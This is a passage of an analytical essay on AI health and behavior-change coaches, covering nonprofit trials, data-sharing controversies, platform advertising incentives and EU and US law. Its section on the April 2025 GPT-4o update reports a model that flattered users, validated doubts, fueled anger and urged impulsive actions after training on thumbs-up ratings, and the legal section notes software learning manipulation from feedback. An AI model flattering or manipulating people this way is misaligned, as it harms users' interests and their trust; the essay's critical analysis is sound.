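*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week test of an early version of the software on 23,003 women, randomly divided into three equal groups. Health workers called about 225 women a week in each of two groups, following the software's ranking in one and the order of enrollment in the other. The third group received no such calls.

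Listening usually declines over time, so the researchers counted "engagement drops." Each week, they subtracted the number of engaged women from the number at the start, then added up the weekly results.

| Group | Engagement drops | Prevented by the calls |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | 1,944 | – |
| Calls in order of enrollment | 1,843 | 101 (5%) |
| Calls chosen by the software | 1,322 | 622 (32%) |

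The software's advantage over no calls was statistically significant. Its advantage over calling in order of enrollment was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.098), though it met the looser standard used in the paper.

The 32 percent figure makes the effect sound larger than it was. The 622 prevented drops, spread over about 7,668 women and seven weeks, raised the share of women listening in an average week by about 1.2 percentage points. But the software used health workers' time well, gaining an extra week of listening for every two or three calls, compared with about 16 calls when workers called women in order of enrollment.

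The effect didn't hold up consistently. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes two more field tests in 2022, with cohorts of 44,000 and 15,000 women, in which the software didn't prevent a significant number of drops. In one of them, its predictions were more accurate than in the original trial. More accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to better choices, because an error matters only if it changes who gets a call. A later version was therefore trained to improve those choices instead of the predictions. In a trial with 9,000 women, it prevented 31 percent of drops, compared with 10 percent for the older method.

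People who listen to advice don't always follow it, and an early survey of women's health habits was inconclusive. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports another attempt to measure those habits, among 34,453 women who had enrolled over three months. The researchers randomly made half of them eligible for calls, and about 1,550 women later answered a phone survey. Among women who had enrolled in the first two months, 30.6 percent of those who got calls said they were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4 percent of the controls. The figures for iron were 28.3 and 23.4 percent, but that difference was not significant. Most other answers hardly differed. There was no significant effect among women who enrolled in the third month, which the researchers think was because those women already listened more.

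The calcium result is encouraging but weak. The survey had 23 questions, so we would expect about one to show a significant difference by chance. The researchers also left out women who hadn't answered the health worker's call, nearly a quarter of those the software chose, but couldn't leave out similar women from the control group. Women who pick up the phone may be more likely to take their supplements anyway. The researchers matched women on their Whittle indexes, which probably removed only part of this selection effect.

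The researchers report another significant result, that women who got calls were better at recalling their baby's birth weight. But 99 percent of both groups said they knew the weight, and the survey counted an answer as correct only if it was 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more. The difference may therefore reflect heavier babies rather than better recall. Tambe and Taneja present the gains in calcium, iron and birth weight as 28, 22 and 9 percent without mentioning any of these problems.

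### A program that helped teenagers quit vaping

This is Quitting, a text-message program from the American anti-tobacco nonprofit Truth Initiative, provides better evidence that nonprofits can change behavior. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2024, Amanda Graham and colleagues randomly assigned 1,503 vapers aged 13 to 17 who wanted to quit to either the program or a control group that got only texts asking about their vaping. After seven months, 37.8 percent of the program group said they hadn't vaped in the past 30 days, compared with 28 percent of the control group.

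That is about one extra quitter for every ten teenagers enrolled, a much larger effect than most nudges have. The participants had already decided to quit, as Luke had decided to take his pills, and the program helped them do it. The trial relied on the teenagers' self-reports, and Truth Initiative's own researchers ran it. The program also tailored its texts without the kind of learning software that ARMMAN used, so the result is evidence that nonprofits can run effective behavior-change programs, but not that they can do so with AI.

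Truth Initiative has an unusual financial advantage because it began with money from the 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies. Most nonprofits have to keep raising funds, which can lead them to use people's data in ways those people never expected.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people, many of them suicidal, by text message. It created a for-profit company, Loris.ai, and gave it access to data from these conversations after removing identifying details. Politico revealed the extent of the arrangement in January 2022. According to Silicon Republic's summary, Loris could use the data to develop customer support software and had promised the charity a share of its revenue. The two organizations had also shared a chief executive for at least a year and a half.

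Board member danah boyd explained the decision in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). Donations were hard to sustain, and technology companies were sending people in crisis to the service while paying too little or nothing toward the cost. The board refused to sell data outright. It thought Loris could teach workers the skills counselors had learned, and that the charity's stake might one day pay for its crisis work. The charity was more enthusiastic in an older post quoted by Truth or Fiction, which included the line "why sell t-shirts when you can sell the thing your organization does best?"

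Crisis Text Line defended itself by saying it had removed personal details, kept control of access and been open about the relationship. It also cited praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC replied that the praise came from a discussion about sharing data with academics, not a technical review, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022). EPIC said that using such private messages for commercial research crossed an ethical line, however carefully the charity had anonymized them.

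That objection seems right to me only in part, because the commercial purpose matters less than whether people had agreed to it. 

The texters had accepted terms of service, but boyd had always assumed that nobody in crisis would read them. She wrote that accepting such terms "is not consent."

Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing three days after Politico's article. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data, and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. Dena Trujillo, its chief executive, wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that the organization had cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and never gained financially. By then, boyd had said that voting to create Loris was a mistake.

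Hansmann's rule didn't prevent any of this. A nonprofit can't pay its surplus to owners, but it can own part of a company that has other investors. Loris had at least one, the investment firm Omidyar Network. Any such investor could have profited from people's conversations with a charity, even if everyone at the charity meant well.

### Donors, technology companies and money

Donors can distort a nonprofit's goals without asking for a profit. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) prominently reports that its programs have reached more than 78 million women and children. Such figures are easy to count and compare, but they include women who hung up on a call after five seconds. ARMMAN's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026) says that hemoglobin rose in 79 percent of participants in a pilot for women with anemia, but gives no comparison group.

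ARMMAN does publish less flattering results. Its *Impact Report* (2025) describes a project that sent extra messages to women with high-risk pregnancies. These women knew more about danger signs than similar women elsewhere (55 percent against 43) but managed their conditions no better (78 percent against 79). A donor who paid only for improved knowledge would have considered the project a success.

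Nonprofits also depend on technology companies. Google's researchers built ARMMAN's models for free and co-wrote the papers on the trials that evaluated them. Google has also given ARMMAN money, including a further $530,000 (IndiaMedToday, 2021). Dasgupta and colleagues say Google's team could see only anonymized data, which limits the risk to privacy. But a charity that relies on a company for its software, part of its income and the evidence that the software works is in a poor position to question any of the three. ARMMAN's other funders include Pfizer and Optum, the technology business of the insurance group UnitedHealth. There is no sign that they influence ARMMAN's advice, but the women who receive it have a right to know who pays for it.

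Nonprofit funding is often uncertain. In March 2025, ARMMAN had raised about three-quarters of its $8.4 million budget for the coming year and a third of what it needed for the year after. Someone forming a habit over several years could lose the service because a foundation changed its priorities.

Few nonprofits can reach a whole population alone. In the first three months of 2025, the charity ARMMAN enrolled 9,459 women through its hospital program in Mumbai. Kilkari, the national message service it runs with India's health ministry, reached 4.1 million. The partnership extends the charity's reach, but the government shares control over who receives the messages and whether they continue.

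### How nonprofits do on the five tests

A charity needs authority to steer people, and its mission statement doesn't provide it. That authority has to come from the people it serves, as when a teenager signs up for help quitting, or from a government that has a mandate and hires the charity to carry it out.

ARMMAN handled consent fairly well in its first trial, where women had agreed in writing and digitally to receive both the recorded messages and the health workers' calls. Crisis Text Line did much worse, because people who wanted a counselor had no realistic chance to consider whether their words could be used commercially. It could have asked for their consent weeks later, when they were safe, and left out anyone who didn't reply.

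ARMMAN and its partners were more open than most companies, publishing the reward, the ranking method and the results of some disappointing trials. But most of that information is in technical papers, which a new mother is unlikely to read. She would learn more from a short recorded message explaining that software helps decide who gets a call and that Google helped build it.

People can usually leave a free service without penalty, but they may lose the only help available. Trujillo writes that two-thirds of the texters who answer Crisis Text Line's survey have no access to professional mental health care. Texters can text a single word to have their data deleted, so they can protect their privacy without giving up the service.

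The hardest test for nonprofits is whether the people they serve can contest their decisions. Customers can take their money elsewhere and citizens can vote, but the people a charity serves usually can't choose its trustees. ARMMAN's annual report lists doctors, entrepreneurs and a retired professor on its board, but doesn't identify any member as a mother from its programs. Public anger ended Crisis Text Line's data sharing within days, but only after journalists had investigated, and few people in a suicidal crisis are likely to look up which companies a helpline owns.

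## Can a platform that profits from attention serve its users' goals?

ARMMAN needed a government's help to reach millions of women, but the largest technology platforms already have audiences that size. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026) reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Google's *A new era for your health and wellness* (2026) reports that Google Search gets over a billion health questions a day. A platform can add a coach to an app that people already open out of habit.

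Platforms also collect data continuously. The University of Illinois screened its workers once a year, while a smartwatch can record heart rate and sleep every night. A social network records who a person's friends are. People often tell an AI assistant why they behave as they do. For example, a nurse might tell ChatGPT that she skips breakfast after night shifts. More than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages are about health care, and seven in ten of its health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

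Few other operators have the engineers to build such software or the means to test it as well as platforms can. Google recruited more than 13,000 people for its PEARL trial by inviting its own Fitbit users. How a platform uses that ability depends a good deal on who pays it.

### What each kind of customer pays for

Advertisers pay for people's attention or for the actions that follow. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for businesses, explains that advertisers can pay for views or clicks and can aim a campaign at people likely to take a further step, such as buying something. An auction weighs each bid by how relevant the ad is to the conversation, and OpenAI suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click.

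Suppose an advertiser pays $4 a click and one ad in a hundred gets a click. Each reply with an ad below it earns 4 cents on average. An assistant that resolves someone's insomnia in three replies earns 12 cents, and one that takes thirty earns $1.20. Advertisers also pay only to promote what they sell, so a mattress company will bid for the attention of someone who sleeps badly, but nobody will bid to suggest going to bed an hour earlier.

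Other customers pay for other things, and software that learned only from revenue would drift in a different direction for each.

| Who pays | What they pay for | What the software would favor |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Views, clicks or purchases | Long or frequent visits, and problems that a product can solve |
| Users, by subscription | Another month of service | Advice that people enjoy and go on needing |
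| Employers or insurers | Enrollment, activity figures or lower medical bills | Keen, healthy participants and cheaper treatment |

*Advertising Will Change AI*, an article from the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, puts the case against advertising most strongly. It describes the advertiser as a second customer with "the real money," whose needs will replace the user's. That goes too far, since advertisers have no reason to pay for an assistant that people have stopped trusting. A company can also train its assistant only on how well it helps users and leave the ads to another team. But managers still choose which version to release, and they will notice if the more helpful one earns less.

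### A feed compared with what its readers wanted

Social networks have had these incentives the longest. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the feed on Twitter, now X, departed from its users' wishes. Twitter's ranking algorithm at the time predicted whether a user would, for example, reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it for two minutes.

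In February 2023, the team recruited 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person, and the team also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants went through both sets in a shuffled order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

Twitter's own experiments found that its ranked feed kept people on the site longer. But users liked the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24), and left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents.

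Asking people what they want has problems too. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. A health coach that let people choose their messages might similarly drop the ones about drinking.

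The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets. The study also covered a single moment, so it can't show the effects of using such a feed for years. Still, the results suggest that engagement is a passable guide to what people want on most subjects but a poor one on subjects that make them angry.

### Facebook's experiments on its users

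Facebook also tested whether it could change what people did and how they felt. On the day of the November 2010 US congressional elections, it put a notice at the top of about 60 million adults' feeds. The notice encouraged them to vote, linked to information on polling places, and showed an "I Voted" button with pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 others got the notice without the pictures, and about 613,000 got no notice.

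Bond and colleagues reported the results in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012). They matched 6.3 million of the users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the notice with their friends' faces than among people who saw no notice. The version without faces had no detectable effect. They estimated that the notice produced 340,000 extra votes, including votes by friends of the people who saw it.

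Few people object to a reminder to vote, but in 2014 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that a platform could remind only supporters of the candidate it preferred, which might decide a close election without anyone noticing. Facebook didn't do this in 2010, because it chose at random who got a reminder, but users had no way to check.

The second experiment, which Yeung criticized, caused far more anger. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 users. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out on any given viewing.

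Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These changes are tiny, and word counts are a crude measure of mood, since people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different.

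The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data. After a public outcry, the journal added a statement of concern that the methods may not have respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. The journal also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research.

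Some ethicists defended the experiment. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that companies change their products all the time without studying the effects, and that it makes little sense to condemn only the ones that run a test. She is right that an untested feed isn't safer than a tested one. But Facebook could still have told people afterward, or asked for volunteers as Google did for PEARL. Public anger also gave companies a reason to keep such results private.

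### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

AI assistants can go wrong in a similar way without any advertisers. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to agree with users far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably added to the flattery because people sometimes prefer to hear that they're right. Someone trying to drink less might well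 give a thumbs-up to an assistant that says one more won't matter.

The update then passed testing because of the same preference. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on users' reactions. The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version.

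In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help, though Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice shows how an assistant could raise long-term satisfaction by soothing people until they give up their goals. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before each release and to block a release over behavior problems even when users like the new version.

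The company deserves credit for explaining the failure candidly, but it gave no figures for how heavily it had weighted the ratings, and outsiders can't rerun the training to check. People caught this failure within days because the flattery was obvious, whereas an AI coach that began excusing missed workouts a little too readily could go unnoticed for years.

### Advertising comes to the assistant

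In January 2026, OpenAI launched its health service in ChatGPT and announced plans to show ads. According to KFF, the health service lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would never influence answers, that the company would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. It also contains the clearest rule on engagement from any of these companies: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

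OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from health topics lasted about three months. In April, the company stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical advice, according to the change history in its *Ad policies*, last updated in November 2026. Conversations about a sensitive health condition or serious mental distress remain off limits. A question about which blood pressure monitor to buy could therefore carry an ad, but a message about a frightening diagnosis should not. When OpenAI updated its February announcement of the ad test in August, it left in a statement that ads couldn't appear near sensitive or regulated topics, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out.

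The same article reports a July test by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.7 percent of the company's commercial health care prompts, compared with 25.9 percent of its commercial prompts on all subjects. The test shows that health is now an ordinary market for ChatGPT ads, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were shopping questions and not personal disclosures.

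OpenAI's ad rules also affect which other operators can reach people. American health insurers, hospitals and supplement sellers can advertise if OpenAI approves them. Governments can't advertise at all, even with public service announcements, so a health ministry couldn't buy a flu shot reminder to appear below a question about the flu. The rules also disallow ads for health coaching, which they group with diet pills and detox programs. Since September, OpenAI has reserved the right to refuse ads that conflict with its competitive position, which could affect any company with a rival coach.

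ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By early December, the rate had reached $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though that followed a Cyber Monday spike and may not last. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a September test of "Sponsored Agents," which let someone who clicks an ad talk to an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. The agent may help the user, but the advertiser is presumably paying for sales.

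Other companies have made different choices about ads. Anthropic says its assistant Claude will stay free of them, while Google shows them in the AI summaries on its search pages, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should also not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). Google also says on the store page for its health coach that people's health data is "not for ads."

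### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check ChatGPT's ads more easily than its answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses who sees the ads, based on an audit the three carried out with Ro Encarnación. The researchers set up 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighborhoods with different incomes and racial makeups, and collected 3,602 ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the ads were clearly separate from the chatbot's answers, as OpenAI had promised.

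Accounts from poorer neighborhoods got more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2 percent for every extra $1,000 of neighborhood income, or about 18 percent for every $10,000. The researchers can't explain the pattern and don't claim that OpenAI targets poorer people. It could reflect whom advertisers wanted to reach.

The promise that ads don't influence answers is harder to test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that OpenAI selects ads separately from the system that writes replies. This makes it less likely that an advertiser could get a product into an answer. But the platform earns more from a longer conversation even if advertisers have no influence on it, so for a coach, the rule against optimizing for time spent matters more than the promise about ads.

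Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it follows this rule. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it compares new versions partly by "usage patterns." A company could keep time spent out of its training and still choose, for each release, the version people returned to most. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) predicted that this pledge would be the hardest for OpenAI to keep, and noted that Meta, Facebook's owner, gets about 98 percent of its revenue from ads. To check, an auditor would need to see the training rewards and the reasons for each release.

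### Google, Weight Watchers and the employer

A platform can avoid advertising by selling to employers, but the user still isn't the customer. Under Google's September 2026 arrangement with Weight Watchers, for example, workers whose employers buy the Weight Watchers program can earn a Fitbit Air tracker and Google's premium health software only after reaching milestones for activity and time in the program, according to Pennic. Their step, heart rate and sleep data then go into their Weight Watchers profiles, where clinical staff can use them.

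Employers and health plans want this partly because weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy are expensive and many workers ask for them. The program supports people who take the drugs, including through an online clinic, so a worker's interests and her employer's may often coincide. They could conflict if she would do best taking an expensive drug for years but her employer would rather pay for a tracker and encouragement. If Google's software learned from whatever persuades employers to renew, it could come to favor the cheaper option without anyone at Google intending it.

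The evidence presented for the program has weaknesses. Weight Watchers says people who log their food at least five days a week lose four times as much weight as those who log it on fewer than three. Much of that difference could arise because people often stop logging when a diet is going badly. The claim that trackers add 950 steps a day is stronger. Shortlister, a directory of vendors for employers, attributes that figure to a review of 37 randomized trials of programs using Fitbits. But those programs may have included help besides the tracker, and PEARL's messages added far fewer steps among people who already owned a Fitbit.

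Selling to employers doesn't remove the incentive to increase engagement. Shortlister presents regular use as central to Google's offer, since an unused tracker helps nobody. Years earlier, Fitbit sold employers a service to help them "validate corporate wellness investments" by comparing their data with that of similar firms. A benefits manager who has to defend a budget will want high participation figures, and requiring people to reach milestones to earn a tracker should help raise those figures, because the trackers will go to people who are already keen.

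### Would subscriptions and competition fix the problem?

The simplest remedy is for users to pay. A subscriber to Google's coach can cancel or switch, since several companies sell assistants of similar quality, and the service doesn't have to satisfy advertisers. Anthropic uses its lack of ads as a selling point, which suggests that customers care. OpenAI itself says it is focused long term on products that people find valuable enough to pay for.

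This is a good argument for preferring subscriptions to ads, but it has limits. ChatGPT had no ads when it started flattering people in 2025. People renew subscriptions to products they enjoy, and a company that refuses to flatter its customers may lose some of them to a competitor that flatters them.

A subscription also earns the company more from customers who continue to need it. At $9.99 a month, someone who learns to plan her meals in three months and then cancels brings in about $30, while someone who relies on the coach for two years brings in about $240. Grateful customers may recommend the coach to friends, which offsets some of the difference. But the company will see the lost $210 in its accounts and may never learn how much revenue the recommendations brought in.

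Many people can't or won't pay enough to avoid ads. ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, costs $8 a month and still shows them. When OpenAI began testing ads, it said people on the free plan could turn them off if they accepted a lower daily limit. If free and cheap assistants steer people toward products and expensive ones don't, the people with the least money to waste will get worse advice.

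Switching services is also hard. Google lets people export their health data, but a new coach would still have to learn which reminders annoy them and why they gave up running. People leaving a social network would have to persuade their friends to move too.

### How platforms do on the five tests

A platform's authority to influence a user depends on what the user came for. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help sleeping, or sets a goal in Google's coach, has authorized advice on that subject, but opening Facebook to see a cousin's wedding photos doesn't authorize it to try to improve the user's mood or diet. No legislature has given platforms that authority either, however good their intentions.

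Assistants can handle consent well if they ask for it at the right moment. People are likely to notice the separate decision to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, but they can more easily overlook the use of their conversations for advertising. In a January letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) warned OpenAI about using intimate conversations to target ads. OpenAI lets people turn off personalized ads and delete the data behind them. A stricter rule would keep health conversations out of ad targeting unless the user had specifically agreed.

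OpenAI is more open than many of the insurers and employers in earlier sections, because it publishes its ad rules and a dated list of changes. The list let outsiders see that the promise about health had changed. But neither OpenAI nor Google tells users how much each reward counts in training, or whether people who got a new version stuck to their goals better than people who didn't. A published privacy promise covers only what the company chose to include. General Motors' customers also thought they were getting a feature that helped them drive.

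Leaving is easy for a paying user of an assistant, harder for someone whose friends are all on one network, and hardest for a worker whose employer rewards them for using the app. Platforms are weakest at letting users contest what the system does. Users can rate an answer, report an ad or correct the coach about a bad knee, and enough public complaints can get an update withdrawn. But one person who thinks the coach has the wrong goal can send feedback, which the company may use as training data.

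## What does existing law allow each operator to do?

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting certain vulnerabilities. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, such as a user who thinks an AI coach has manipulated them, can complain to a national regulator.

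### What the European bans cover

To enforce the ban on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. Somebody marketed, launched or used an AI system.
2. The system used techniques that are subliminal (outside conscious awareness), purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The techniques were meant to distort people's behavior materially, or had that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a choice the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
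4. That choice caused someone significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained these conditions in its February 2025 *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count. The Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, though the courts will ultimately decide what the bans mean.

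The EU AI Act can prohibit manipulation that nobody intended. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques in systems meant to change behavior, but the final version also covers systems that have that effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission notes that software can learn manipulation from human feedback, as the chatbot therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiments did. A company has a defense if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

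Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. When a system tailors its manipulation closely to one person, they can consider its effect on that person instead.

The other ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, but still has to show material distortion of behavior and significant harm. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this ban because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it might break the general ban on manipulation.

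### Two invented coaches

Suppose Lena uses a free sleep coach, and a supplement maker secretly pays the operator for every sale. The software has learned that Lena buys things when she is anxious. At 2 a.m. it tells her that bad sleep is damaging her heart and recommends a €40 jar of pills.

Tom pays for an app to help him quit smoking. It messages him at the times he is usually tempted and describes each cigarette as a setback. It never explains that it chose those times and words because they had worked on him before.

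| What a regulator must show | Lena's coach | Tom's coach |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system in use | Yes | Yes |
| A manipulative or deceptive technique | Very likely, since it hides the sponsor and exploits her fear | Arguable, since it is truthful but doesn't explain its methods |
| A materially distorted decision | Probably, if she wouldn't otherwise have bought the pills | Probably not, since he had already decided to quit |
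| Significant harm | Unlikely from one jar of harmless pills | No, only some weeks of discomfort |
| Likely result | Not banned | Not banned |

Lena's coach could break the ban if she stopped taking a prescribed drug, or if it kept selling to her until she was in debt. If the coach targeted people with dementia, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might apply. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people's mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

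Ordinary consumer law protects Lena better, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require proof of significant harm. A regulator only has to show that a misleading practice is likely to affect an average consumer's buying decision, and concealing a paid recommendation would probably meet that test.

Tom's coach resembles another of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission thinks these bans don't cover it because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. But the Commission doesn't say that the smokers asked for help. By the same reasoning, an insurer or a ministry could secretly steer people toward healthy habits they never chose, provided nobody was likely to suffer significant harm. Some philosophers would still call that manipulation, and other laws might forbid it.

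A helpful goal isn't a complete defense, though. The Commission also describes a chatbot meant to improve users' health that leads them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The chatbot would be illegal if someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result and the provider hadn't taken suitable precautions.

Two other bans in the Act affect particular operators. Insurers can't use AI to set life insurance premiums from unrelated banking data. An insurer that set prices using sleep data someone had given a coach would raise a similar problem. Insurers can, however, charge drivers more for speeding recorded by a telematics device if the increase is proportionate. Employers can't use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out a workplace coach that listens for stress in people's voices.

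### What changed in Europe in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the bans on manipulation unchanged. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on December 2.

More important for insurers and employers, the amendments postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027. These duties, which include managing risks and providing human oversight, will apply to AI that assesses people's risk for life or health insurance or that informs many employment decisions. A coach that only gives advice would probably not be high-risk, but software that used its data to set premiums or choose whom to promote could be. A separate rule, in force since August 2026, requires chatbots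 to disclose that they are AI, but not what they are designed to achieve.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the proposal would forbid any business to run an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An existing EU ban on such designs covers only online platforms and has large exceptions. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for some widespread violations.

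The proposal would also ban ads targeted by profiling people's health data. The Commission considered a wider ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising doesn't include it. A company might therefore argue that it targeted Lena because she shops at 2 a.m., not because of anything it knew about her health.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposed act includes an off switch for addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that the act still leaves users with too much responsibility for protecting themselves. Users who haven't noticed that a feature is steering them are unlikely to switch it off.

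None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, which would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

### How much can an American employer pay?

US law has no general ban on manipulative AI, but it limits the rewards that employers attach to health insurance. Under the Affordable Care Act and related rules, the limit depends on what workers have to do to earn the reward. A "participatory" program rewards people for taking part, for example by attending a class. A "health-contingent" program requires them to complete a health-related activity, such as a walking program, or to reach a result, such as a target weight.

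Porte Brown's *New Federal Guidance Addresses Employer-Sponsored Wellness Programs* (2026) explains that health-contingent rewards generally can't exceed 30 percent of the total cost of coverage, or 50 percent for programs to prevent or reduce tobacco use. The total includes the employer's share of the premium. If covering one worker costs $9,000 a year, the general limit is $2,700, which is more than a tenth of the $25,000 that a full-time worker at BJ's earned. The limits apply to surcharges for missing a target as well as discounts for reaching it.

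| What the employer rewards | Main federal limit in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attending a class or opening a coach's messages | No cap under the insurance rules |
| Finishing a walking program or reaching a target weight | 30% of the cost of coverage |
| Avoiding or giving up tobacco | 50% of the cost of coverage |
| Answering medical questions or having a blood test | Participation must be voluntary, but no rule defines that as a sum of money |

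These limits can encourage employers to reward a poor proxy for the behavior they want to change. The 30 percent cap applies to an employer that pays people to walk more, but probably not to one that pays them to open messages about walking.

Health-contingent programs must also be reasonably designed to promote health or prevent disease. They must give people who can't reasonably meet the original standard another way to earn the reward. A worker with a bad hip might swim instead of walking. Smokers can usually avoid a surcharge by completing a course on quitting.

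That last arrangement has led to more than 80 proposed class actions, according to Groom's *Clearing the Air*. Suppose a smoker pays a $50 monthly surcharge and finishes the course at the end of June. The main dispute is whether the employer can just stop charging her in July or must also refund the $300 she has already paid. On August 26, 2026, three federal departments said that for now they wouldn't act against plans that refuse the refund. But their guidance doesn't bind the courts, as Ogletree points out, so workers can still sue.

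### When is a medical question voluntary?

The Americans with Disabilities Act also generally forbids employers to ask workers about disabilities or require medical exams unless the job makes it necessary. It makes an exception for "voluntary" health programs but doesn't define "voluntary". The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers questions about a spouse's illnesses, has a similar exception.

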